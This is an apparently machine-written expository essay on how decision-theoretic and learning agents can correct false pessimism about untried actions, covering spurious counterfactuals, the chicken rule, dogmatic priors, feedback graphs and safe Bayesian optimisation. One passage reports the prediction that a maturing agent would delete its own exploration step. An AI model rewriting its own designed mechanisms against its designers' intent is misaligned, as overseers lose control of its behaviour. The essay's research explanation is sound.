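# Whether an agent can learn that a feared action is safe without taking it

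## An agent that never tries what it wrongly fears

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and has a stake in the results, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. To choose well, it has to estimate what each action is worth, and most of its evidence comes from the actions it takes. An agent that overestimates an action takes it, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate, but an agent that underestimates an action avoids it and may never get evidence of the mistake.

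The standard remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, whatever it believes. This does almost no harm when a program is picking which headline to show on a web page. It is dangerous when the agent can do something irreversible, which raises the question of whether the agent could learn that a feared action is safe without taking it.

An agent comes to the same river every day and can either wade across or use a bridge. Wading is worth 0. Using the bridge is worth +10 if it holds and −10 if it collapses. The agent gives the bridge a 0.1 chance of holding, so it values using it at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and it wades. If p is the chance of holding, using the bridge is worth 20p − 10, so the agent would use it only if it thought p was above 0.5. The bridge is sound, so the agent forgoes 10 every day forever without seeing anything it would recognise as a loss.

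An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action, or the probability of each possible action, after any history of actions and observations. Here the policy is to wade, whatever has happened so far. The belief behind it is an example of false pessimism, meaning a belief that an action is worse than it is, held strongly enough that the agent never takes the action. An agent that gave the bridge a 0.6 chance of being safe would also be too pessimistic, but it would still cross and learn from the result.

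A more patient agent might cross once to find out whether the bridge is safe. Suppose it thinks the bridge is either sound for good or rotten for good, so that one crossing settles the matter, and it expects N visits and counts them all equally. Crossing on the first day is then worth 0.1 × 10N − 0.9 × 10, or N − 9, so an agent that expects ten visits or more should try the bridge. The agent in the example wades for ever because it considers only the current day. But patience helps less when the feared loss is larger. If the agent thinks a collapse would lose it 1,000 instead of 10, crossing is worth N − 900, and even a patient agent keeps wading unless it expects more than 900 visits.

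### Two faults that look alike from the riverbank

The agent at the river has an ordinary false belief about whether the bridge is sound. Perhaps it heard a bad report, saw a similar bridge fall, or started out with the wrong estimate. Its own choice matters only because staying off the bridge keeps it from getting the evidence that would correct the belief. Programs that learn from reward run into this problem constantly. Many of them keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is in each situation. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* describes a program that always picks the action with the highest current estimate, so it keeps repeating that action and does not explore enough to find a lower-rated one that is better. A commenter on *open problems regarding counterfactuals* pointed out that the problem arises without any "exotic" decision theory.

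A stranger fault appears once the agent can reason about itself. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses to introduce the subject. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, and it chooses by looking for proofs of sentences such as "if I take the ten, I get x dollars". In formal logic, an if-sentence is true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent is going to take the five, the sentence "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true simply because the agent doesn't take the ten. An agent that proves this sentence, and also proves that taking the five gets it five dollars, will compare five dollars with nothing and take the five, which makes the sentence true.

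Demski and Garrabrant show that a simple proof-searching agent enters this circle if it searches for long enough. It does so by way of Löb's theorem, a result about sentences whose truth would follow from their own provability. Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid, so further thought does not get it out.

Demski and Garrabrant call a false low evaluation of an action a spurious counterfactual when it holds up only because it leads the agent not to take the action. Suppose the agent at the river proves that it will wade. "If I cross, the bridge collapses" is then true simply because the agent does not cross, so the agent values crossing at −10 and wades. This can happen even if the agent has a perfect engineering survey. It could also prove "if I cross, I get 10" from the survey, because both conditionals are true when it does not cross. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen,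 2014) warns that the agent may find the vacuous proof first and stop looking before it finds the proof from the survey.

Both agents wade, so an onlooker can't tell them apart. A survey that raises p above 0.5 corrects the agent with the ordinary false belief, but it may not help the agent with the spurious counterfactual, because that agent's error is in how it reasons about its own choice.

The phrase "what I get if I cross" is ambiguous, which is part of the difficulty. An agent's *conditional expectation* for an action is the value it expects after adding "I take this action" to its beliefs. Its *counterfactual expectation* is the value it assigns to what would happen if it took the action, however it computes that value. The two agree for most everyday choices, but they differ when taking the action would be evidence about the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that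 is confident it will take the left-hand path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it adds "I go right" to its beliefs, it concludes that it must have gone insane and expects many bad things to follow. Its conditional expectation for going right is therefore very low, for reasons unrelated to the right-hand path, and an agent that goes left only because of that expectation is reasoning badly.

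An agent that is certain it will not cross is worse off still, because it has no conditional expectation for crossing at all. The conditional probability of B given A is P(B and A) / P(A). If A is crossing, this agent has P(A) = 0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The two faults are not always easy to separate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post on a research forum, puts the five-and-ten choice to an agent that relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a market of computable traders. One trader holds most of the money. It pushes down the price of "taking the ten pays well" by buying conditional contracts, which are bets that the market refunds if their condition does not occur. The agent reads the prices and takes the five. Because it did not take the ten, the trader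 gets its money back and does the same again in the next round. This involves no empty if-sentence, and as in the ordinary case, a false estimate goes untested. But no evidence supports the low price, which persists because the agent acts on it.

### Two ways to force the trial

Forced exploration is any rule that makes an agent take actions it does not judge best, so that it learns what they do. The simplest form is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with a small fixed probability ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent at the river crosses about once in a hundred days, whatever it thinks of the bridge. If it believes that the bridge is either sound or rotten for good, the first safe crossing ends its pessimism. If its estimate of 0.1 works like a memory of one success in ten crossings, it needs nine more successes to raise the estimate above 0.5, which take about 900 days at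 this rate.

Epsilon-exploration was meant to fix both faults. It gives the agent real observations of the feared action, which soon correct the ordinary false belief. It also keeps the probability of every action above zero, so that conditional expectations exist and are based on something that happened. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. An agent that could tell exploration days from normal days might conclude that crossing is safe only on exploration days and keep expecting a collapse on all the others. They suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

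Even then, the agent can learn the wrong lesson. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a random exploration step, the theft may benefit it, because the interviewer could not foresee it or sees no point in punishing a freak event. If the agent has a settled habit of stealing, the interviewer foresees the theft and does not hire it. The agent's data about random thefts are therefore accurate but mislead it about what would happen if it stole deliberately.

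The other form of forced exploration is the chicken rule, which comes from work on agents that choose by proof. An agent that follows it immediately takes any action it proves, or becomes certain, that it will not take. The rule is named after the phrase "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov, and Slepnev (2011) made it the first step of a three-step agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy with the best expected result, assuming it follows that policy. The oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists.) The agent first checks whether its logic proves that it will not take some action, and takes that action if so. Otherwise it looks for a proof of what each action yields, then takes the action with the highest yield.

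The first step ensures that a sound logic, one that proves only truths, cannot prove that the agent will not cross the bridge. If it did, the agent would cross, and the logic would have proved a falsehood. Without such a proof, the empty if-sentences no longer follow. The logic also cannot prove that crossing yields −10, because that proof and the genuine proof that crossing yields 10 would together prove that the agent does not cross.

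So an agent with a sound logic never has to carry out the threat. (A separate puzzle called Troll Bridge deals with an agent that doubts its own logic.) The chicken rule in this pure form requires no risky trials, but it also produces no observations, so it doesn't correct an ordinary false belief about the timber. Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. But he proves that, for a simple class of agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, a close analogue of the rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available action.

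When the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, it sometimes carries out the threat. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 forum post, describes the version for logical inductors, in which the agent takes an action when it is sufficiently certain that it won't. Such an agent occasionally crosses the bridge, along with taking every other action available to it.

### The button

Suppose one of the agent's actions is pressing a button that destroys the world, and the agent correctly believes that pressing it would be a disaster. Under epsilon-exploration, this belief doesn't make the agent any less likely to press the button when it explores. If it presses with probability 0.001 at each decision, the world has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand decisions and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

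Exploring less and less over time does not help unless exploration almost stops. An agent that presses the button with probability 1/(n + 1) at decision n avoids it for N decisions with probability 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. If the probability instead halves at each decision, starting at 1/2, the world has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But an agent that explores the sound bridge on that schedule has the same chance of never trying it, and any schedule that is sure to try the bridge eventually would also be sure to press the button. The post *density zero exploration* (2017), which writes up an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, explains that designers cannot use the halving schedule because a rich enough trader can outlast a finite total amount of exploration and keep betting against a good action for ever.

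*Musings on Exploration* gives less fanciful examples, including launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. It predicts that a maturing agent will delete its exploration step because of dangers like these. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that understood the step's purpose would have a reason to keep it.

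In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) closed off much of the hope that a cleverer exploration scheme could avoid the danger. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that in every computable environment the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. This is a modest demand, since an agent stuck in a trap satisfies it by making the best of the trap. They also assume that the real environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent will with probability 1 be either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for an agent that no longer gets recurring opportunities to bring about its own destruction.

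The core of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often. Then there is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to keep trying that course of action indefinitely. If each try carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

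The theorem does not apply to an agent that is willing to stop trying. Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show how this can happen with AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments and maximises its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. A single try at the outset is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and further tries are no longer worthwhile. If the rewards do in fact begin at step 200, the agent will have reasoned correctly but will still get only half the reward it could have had from then on.

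Cohen and colleagues regard it as reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that don't. But an agent that stops will remain wrongly pessimistic about an action unless it can learn about the action without taking it. There are four possible ways to do this: inferring from a model it has built from other actions, trying the action in a simulation, watching or asking someone else who takes it, and logical proof.

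## What could count as evidence about an action never taken

Inference, simulation, observation and proof give an agent very different material, but an agent that reasons with probabilities weighs all of it by one rule. It takes the hypotheses it has about the bridge and works out how probable the new information would be under each. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds of "sound" afterwards = odds of "sound" before × P(data if sound) / P(data if rotten)

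The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The agent at the river starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the bridge is sound. If it considers only the current day, it will cross once the odds are better than even, so it needs data more than nine times as probable with a sound bridge as with a rotten one. Suppose it finds fresh cart tracks leading off the far end, which it thinks had a 0.95 chance of being there if the bridge is sound and a 0.05 chance if it is rotten. The ratio is 19, so the new odds are 19 to 9. The agent now gives the bridge a 0.68 chance of holding and values crossing at about +3.6. It has lost its false pessimism without stepping on the bridge.

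Data improve the agent's opinion of an untaken action only if they are more probable when the action is safe than when it is harmful, which means the ratio of the two probabilities must be above 1. Many observations fail this condition. If the water at the ford is equally likely to be cold whether the bridge is sound or rotten, each cold morning has a ratio of 1, and wading a thousand times teaches the agent nothing about the bridge. The word of a ferryman who loses fares to the bridge, and would call it rotten in either case, also has a ratio of 1. Even data that meet the condition can't help an agent that starts out giving "sound" a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero odds by any finite ratio leaves them at zero.

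*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a textbook-style statement of the principle that beliefs after the data depend on the data only through the likelihood. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) draws a consequence for agents that act. The weights such an agent gives to its models of the world do not depend on the policy that picked its actions, as long as the policy gave each of those actions some chance. This is because the probability of a history is the product of a factor for how the agent chooses and a factor for how the world responds. The first factor is the same under every model, so it cancels.

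A forced trial is therefore not a special kind of evidence. Crossing the bridge is informative because the hypotheses "sound" and "rotten" predict sharply different outcomes, and any other observation on which their predictions differed as sharply would be equally informative. The cancellation requires that the world respond only to what the agent does. It fails in Demski and Garrabrant's example of an applicant for a security guard job, because the interviewer responds to how the applicant's program makes its choices.

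The agent is in real trouble if two hypotheses give the same probability to everything it will ever observe. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay where they began. The hypotheses may still disagree completely about what would happen on the bridge, but an agent that always wades never observes that. (Conditional contracts on crossing escape correction in the same way.)

### A prior that experience cannot correct

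*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) turns this observation into a theorem about AIXI, an agent that weighs all computable environments. For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct starting beliefs that make AIXI follow that policy as long as it yields more than a tiny reward. They call this a dogmatic prior because it assigns high probability to permanent punishment for any departure from the policy.

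Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The river example fits if we rescale its rewards of −10, 0 and +10 to 0, 0.5 and 1. Let π be the policy of always wading. Let ξ be an ordinary open-minded set of beliefs, a weighted average of all computable environments that gives each one positive weight.

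The proof first constructs another environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν gives each observation and reward the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first departure from π onward, every reward in ν is 0. Because ξ and π are computable in the sense the theory requires, ν is too, so it is among the environments that AIXI considers.

Leike and Hutter then mix the two, using a small positive number ε:

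ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

These weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters. The mixture ξ′ still gives some weight to every computable environment, so the agent has not ruled any of them out.

Now let the agent follow π and collect a history h of any length. Since ν copies ξ along the way, ν(h) = ξ(h). The weight the agent gives to ν after seeing h is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

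The history no longer appears in the formula, so the weight is the same after a million days as on the first. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), stays on ξ.

If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most

[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. If it keeps to π, the two environments agree, and it expects whatever ξ alone would lead it to expect. So whenever ξ values π at more than ε, keeping to π is the only optimal action.

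With ε = 0.01, the weight on the punishing environment stays at 0.990, and departing is worth at most 0.0099. Wading is worth 0.5, so the agent wades, even if the bridge is sound and would have given a reward of 1 every day. Patience does not help here as it did against a single day's loss of 10, because the punishment lasts as long as the reward would, and the bound already allows for perfect rewards forever. The agent might stop wading if a flood made wading nearly worthless, because it would then lose little by trying the bridge.

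Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3, when guessing at random would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs, a dogmatic prior can keep it on any arm with a positive average payoff.

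Such an agent can still learn well. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, and only its estimates for actions it does not take can stay wrong. A long record of accurate predictions is therefore no reason to trust the agent's belief about the bridge.

The problem does not depend on ν, which copies an enormous mixture of environments and looks contrived. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), instead gives each ordinary environment its own punishing twin, which behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy. The twins share a weight of 1 − ε and the originals share ε, so departing has an expected value of at most ε. In the river example, "the bridge is sound" has the twin "the bridge is sound until I change my habits", which the agent believes instead.

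A prior that favours simple hypotheses might give the twins less weight, but that changes the agent's initial beliefs, and nothing it sees while wading could have the same effect. Another option is to exclude permanent punishment. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents do learn to act optimally if they consider only ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly worlds in which every mistake is recoverable, and if they look further and further ahead. But an agent should not assume that it lives in such a world if one of its available actions might destroy the world.

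*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result for groups of agents. It uses Kalai and Lehrer's subjective Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which each agent's policy is the best one given what the agent believes, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The paper proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies an equilibrium of this kind. It calls this a "triviality result", since a condition that every set of policies can meet cannot be used to tell which are good.

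The same paper explains when false beliefs about untaken actions do less damage. Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player sees every move, knows its own payoff for each combination of moves, and is uncertain only about how the others will play. In these games, any behaviour that emerges could also have emerged among players with correct beliefs about one another. This guarantee no longer holds when agents have to learn their own rewards, as the agent at the river does.

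*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also considers an agent that counts itself as part of the world it models. That agent can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. This belief can keep the agent following the policy even if departing from it would not cause any punishment.

Some designers want this effect. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that believes rewards can fall as low as a large negative number −L, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After the agent has received good rewards for a while, it avoids novel schemes because it cannot rule out that they lead to −L. If L is 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance of getting −L for ever lowers the expected value of a scheme that otherwise yields 1 for ever to about −1. This caution is useful in an agent built to avoid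 unforeseen disasters, but the agent will be just as wary of a sound bridge if crossing it is novel enough.

### Two agents with the same fear

The dogmatic agent is an extreme case because it expects punishment for any change of habit. A milder belief can likewise block a particular kind of evidence. Suppose an agent splits its belief about the bridge among three hypotheses: the bridge is sound, it collapses for everyone, or it collapses only for this agent.

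Two agents give "sound" a probability of 0.10, so both value crossing at −8 and wade. But they divide the other 0.90 differently. The trusting agent gives 0.88 to "collapses for everyone" and 0.02 to "collapses only for me". The suspicious agent gives them 0.50 and 0.40.

Both agents then watch a hundred strangers cross safely, which rules out "collapses for everyone". The safe crossings were equally probable under the other two hypotheses, so the ratio of those hypotheses' probabilities does not change, and each agent only rescales them to add up to 1.

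| | Sound | Collapses for everyone | Collapses only for me | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting agent, before | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −8 |
| Trusting agent, after | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | +6.67 |
| Suspicious agent, before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −8 |
| Suspicious agent, after | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | −6 |

The trusting agent crosses the bridge and finds out whether it holds for it too. The suspicious agent keeps wading, and watching another thousand strangers cross would make no difference, because they would cross safely whether the bridge is sound or collapses only for that agent.

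Weaker evidence of the same kind has the same limits. Suppose that instead of seeing the strangers, each agent finds fresh footprints on the far bank every morning. The footprints are certain to appear if strangers can use the bridge, and have a 0.5 chance of appearing if nobody can, since someone may have waded. Each morning's footprints halve the weight of "collapses for everyone" relative to the other two. On the fourth morning, the trusting agent's value for crossing rises above zero, to +1.43. The suspicious agent's value is −6.24 by then, and it approaches −6 without ever passing it.

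Both agents would have rated crossing at −8, so asking them how bad it would be could not have predicted this. The result depends on how much of each agent's pessimism comes from hypotheses that the evidence can test, rather than from hypotheses that it can't. A program that stores only a single Q-value for crossing does not keep this information.

The two agents differ in how strongly they hold the *transfer assumption*, the belief that what is true in the evidence is also true when this agent takes this action by choice. The evidence may come from other actions, a simulator or another agent. Here the strength of the assumption is the probability that the bridge holds for the agent, given that it holds for strangers. That is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, for the trusting agent and 0.10/0.50, or 0.20, for the suspicious one. Even forced exploration depends on a transfer assumption, because an agent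 that crosses at random has to believe that deliberate crossings would turn out the same way.

An agent must be far more confident that its evidence transfers when it risks a catastrophe than when it only risks getting wet. If a collapse had a value of −1,000 instead of −10, the trusting agent would value crossing at about −158 even after watching the strangers. It would cross only if its initial probability for "collapses only for me" had been below 0.001.

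The suspicious agent's beliefs are consistent, even if they sound paranoid, and it could have good grounds for them. It may be much heavier than the strangers, in which case it can test its fear by watching other heavy loads cross. If the bridge fails only under loads above a tonne, it should also fail under a two-tonne cart, so an agent that sees such a cart cross can drop the hypothesis. If the agent instead fears that the bridge will fail only for it, for no reason that would show up anywhere else, no one can test that from the bank.

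### When one action reveals another's payoff

A branch of machine learning theory describes exactly what an agent can learn about one action by taking another, provided that what it learns is known to carry over. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) studies a player who chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. A feedback graph, an idea the paper takes from Mannor and Shamir, shows which losses the player sees. Each action is a point in the graph, and an arrow from action i to action j means that whenever the player takes i, it sees j's loss for that round. An arrow from an action to itself, called a self-loop, means that the player sees the loss of that action when it takes it.

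An investor who puts everything into one stock each day can look up the prices of all the others that evening, so the graph has every possible arrow. A website operator who shows a visitor one advertisement never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another, so the graph has only self-loops. Other cases fall in between, such as that of a fruit packer who learns whether an apple was good by tasting it before throwing it away, but learns nothing by shipping it untasted.

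Alon and colleagues measure the player by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best over all T rounds. They ask how fast regret must grow when the best possible player meets the worst possible sequence of losses. For a graph that is fixed and known to the player, the answer takes one of three forms, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

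- √(αT), if every action has either a self-loop or an arrow from every other action. Here α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between them.
- δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), if every action has at least one incoming arrow but some action fails the stricter test above. Here δ is the smallest number of actions that between them reveal all the actions failing that test.
- T, if some action has no incoming arrow at all.

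Over a million rounds, with α and δ equal to 1, total regret comes to about 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000 in the three cases. Regret per round shrinks towards zero in the first two cases. It does not shrink in the third, so the player never learns.

To see why, suppose that in the river example wading always carries a loss of 0.5, while crossing the bridge carries a loss of either 0 in every round or 1 in every round, and no arrow points to crossing. The player sees the same things in both cases, so it has to cross in the same fraction q of rounds. Its regret is (1 − q)T/2 if the bridge is sound and qT/2 if it is rotten. For any q, at least one of these is T/4 or more, which is the lower bound that Alon and colleagues prove for all such graphs. The likelihood condition fails here, and the bound measures the regret that results.

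The T^(2/3) rate arises instead when the player can learn about the bridge only by spending a day on a nearby hill, which gets it no closer to the other side. To detect that one action is better than another by an average of d, it needs about 1/d² days on the hill, and it loses something on each of them. If it doesn't detect the difference, it loses about d × T over the whole game. The worst case is the d that makes these two losses equal, which is about T^(−1/3), and both losses are then about T^(2/3). A bridge that is either always sound or always rotten is much easier, because one clear look from the hill is enough to tell which it is.

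A problem with only self-loops counts as easy in this theory because the player is expected to try every action. An agent that refuses to cross the bridge learns nothing from the bridge's self-loop. Only arrows from actions it is willing to take can help it. The algorithm that Alon and colleagues use to reach their bounds keeps some probability on every action throughout, including feared ones, which is tolerable when no loss can exceed 1.

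Part of that algorithm suits an agent that won't cross. When the player sees an action's loss, the algorithm divides it by the probability that the player would see it in that round. Otherwise it records zero. If the agent climbs the hill one day in ten, it multiplies each loss it sees from there by ten, which makes the estimates correct on average. The calculation uses the probability of *seeing* the bridge's loss, which can be positive even if the agent never crosses.

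In a stronger example from Alon and colleagues, a police officer stands at one of K places each day, and criminals who see the officer commit no crime. The evening report lists the crimes committed everywhere else, so the officer never learns whether standing in the chosen place prevented anything. In the graph, each action has an arrow to every other action but none to itself. Regret still grows no faster, up to a constant factor, than if the officer could see everything. A learner can therefore do well without ever seeing the result of the action it takes, if it sees the results of all the others.

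All this holds because transfer is built into the graph. By definition, an arrow from wading to crossing means that a player who wades sees the loss it would have suffered on the bridge. The environment also fixes all the losses before the game begins, so it cannot respond to the player. This rules out the punishing environment of the dogmatic prior. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) studies the case in which the environment can respond to the player's earlier moves.

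The player must also know which actions are informative. Alon and colleagues show that if the arrows change from round to round and the player sees them only after choosing, the factor δ^(1/3) becomes K^(1/3) in the worst case. This is because the player has to guess which action will reveal the one it wants to know about. With a thousand actions, one of which reveals everything in any given round, regret is about ten times as large. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (2016) covers players who never see the whole graph.

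Later papers relax the requirement that observations be exact. In *Online learning with noisy side observations*, Kocák, Neu and Valko (2026) weight each arrow by the quality of what it reveals. Their algorithm's regret still grows with the square root of T, with α replaced by a quantity that accounts for the weights. This kind of random noise averages out over many rounds.

A constant error does not average out. *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) treats a case in which an arrow reveals the other action's reward only approximately, and traces how the error affects the regret. If the agent's observations can be wrong by up to some amount in the same direction every time, two actions whose payoffs differ by less than that amount can appear in the wrong order forever. The suspicious agent's payoff on the bridge could differ from a stranger's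 by as much as 20, the full difference between the best and worst outcomes. To rely on what happens to strangers, the agent would need a separate reason to think the gap is small.

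## Inferring the outcome from actions already taken

A doctor has two drugs. On its own, the first improves a patient's condition by 3 points and the second by 4. She has never combined them, because she fears the result. We can describe each treatment by two numbers, one for the dose of each drug. The treatments she has tried are (1,0) and (0,1), and the one she fears is (1,1). If each drug contributes a fixed amount per dose, whatever else the patient takes, then

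value = 3 × (dose of first drug) + 4 × (dose of second drug)

and the combination should be worth 7. She has good evidence about a treatment that nobody has received.

This works because the model has two unknowns and she has measured both. She could also predict the effect of any other mixture of the two drugs, but not the effect of a third drug, which none of her patients has taken. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves a more general result. If the effects of interventions add up inside a system, data on some interventions determine the effect of any new one that is a weighted sum of them, when all are measured from a common baseline.

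But drugs can interact. To allow for this, add a third term to the formula:

c × (dose of first drug) × (dose of second drug)

In every treatment the doctor has tried, one of the doses is 0, so this term is 0 whatever c is. The combination is worth 7 if c is 0 and −13 if c is −20. Everything she has seen is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and it would stay 1 however many more patients she treated with single drugs. She has to base her opinion of c on something else, such as chemistry or her experience with similar pairs of drugs.

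### Certifying neighbours one test at a time

When actions differ by degree, an agent may only need to assume instead that similar actions have similar results. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this assumption in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which tests an action only after certifying that the action's value is above a safety threshold.

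To start, SafeOpt needs at least one action known to be safe, a measure of the distance between actions, and a number L, the most that value can change per unit of distance. It models the unknown values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, which gives a best guess and a margin of error for each action. The margin is small near actions the agent has tested often and large far from them.

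Suppose an agent controls the frequency dial of a nerve stimulator, and a setting with a value below 0 causes the patient pain. The agent has measured the value of setting 10 as 5 ± 0.5, so the true value is at least 4.5. It also knows that the value changes by at most 2 per unit on the dial, so turning the dial by d units leaves a value of at least 4.5 − 2d. That bound stays at or above 0 for d up to 2.25, so SafeOpt certifies every setting from 7.75 to 12.25 as safe after trying only setting 10.

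Setting 13 is 3 away, so this measurement cannot certify it. But the agent can now test setting 12, which is worth at least 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. If it measures 4 ± 0.5 there, setting 12 is worth at least 3.5, which certifies everything within 1.75 of it, up to 13.75. Setting 13 is then worth at least 1.5, so the agent can try it. If setting 12 had measured 1.5 ± 0.5 instead, the certified range would have reached only 12.5, and the agent could not yet have tried setting 13.

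SafeOpt looks at the certified actions that might be the best and those that might certify something new if they turned out well, and tests whichever has the widest margin of error. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that always tests the most promising certified action. On 100 randomly generated functions, the simpler rule did worse on average because it neglected mediocre actions at the edge of the certified region and sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. SafeOpt is thus a kind of forced exploration limited to actions it has certified.

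They also ran SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the danger threshold. One user had given *Return of the Jedi* full marks. SafeOpt's first four suggestions were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth suggestion from an algorithm with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

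Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe action and eventually finds one that is nearly the best it can reach. But it may be unable to reach the best action overall. Suppose setting 14.5 on the stimulator is painful, with a value of −1, while setting 18 is safe and worth 5. Because value changes by at most 2 per unit, any setting x below 14.5 is worth at most −1 + 2 × (14.5 − x). A measurement at x certifies settings as safe up to half that value away, a distance of at most 14 − x. So no measurement below the painful setting, however precise, can certify anything above 14, and the agent will never try setting 18.

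Sui and colleagues point out that this limit applies to any algorithm that can learn values only to within some margin of error and can rely only on the bound L. Such an algorithm can never certify an action outside the region that these chains of tests can reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as finding the best action in the largest safe region that the agent can reach from its starting point.

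A gap can also block the agent when nothing in it is dangerous. If the dial had no settings between 13 and 20, the agent could use setting 13 to certify setting 20 only if setting 13 were worth at least 14. The agent at the river has an extreme version of this problem, because it has no actions between wading and crossing the bridge. It would be better off if it could test the planks by rolling heavier and heavier stones onto them.

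All of these certificates depend on L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists a known L among the requirements of the original algorithm, and notes that some popular variants determine which actions are safe without it. Those variants rely on the Gaussian process alone, but its margins of error also depend on an assumption about how smooth the curve is. An agent's tests can show that L is too low, if two measurements differ by more than L allows, but not that it is high enough, because the curve may be steeper where the agent has not looked.

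### What a causal model adds

A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with probabilities for each effect given its causes. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, moisture and a soil nutrient. Each season she can control at most one of the three, for instance by putting up shades to keep the field cool, and the others vary naturally. If the three vary independently and nothing else affects the crop, the crop does as well in a naturally cool season as it would under shades, so she can learn the effect of shading without ever putting up shades.

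Their algorithm spends half its rounds observing and the other half trying the interventions whose conditions rarely arose naturally. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the expected shortfall of the action it finally picks is proportional to √(m/T) after T rounds, where m depends on how many conditions are rare. An algorithm that doesn't use the causal model has a shortfall proportional to √(N/T), where N is the number of factors. With 50 factors, each equally likely to be high or low, m is 2, so the causal algorithm's shortfall is about a fifth as large. If every factor is always low unless someone intervenes, m equals N and the advantage disappears. A farmer afraid of an intervention would have to skip the second half, and she would learn only about conditions that arise without her intervening.

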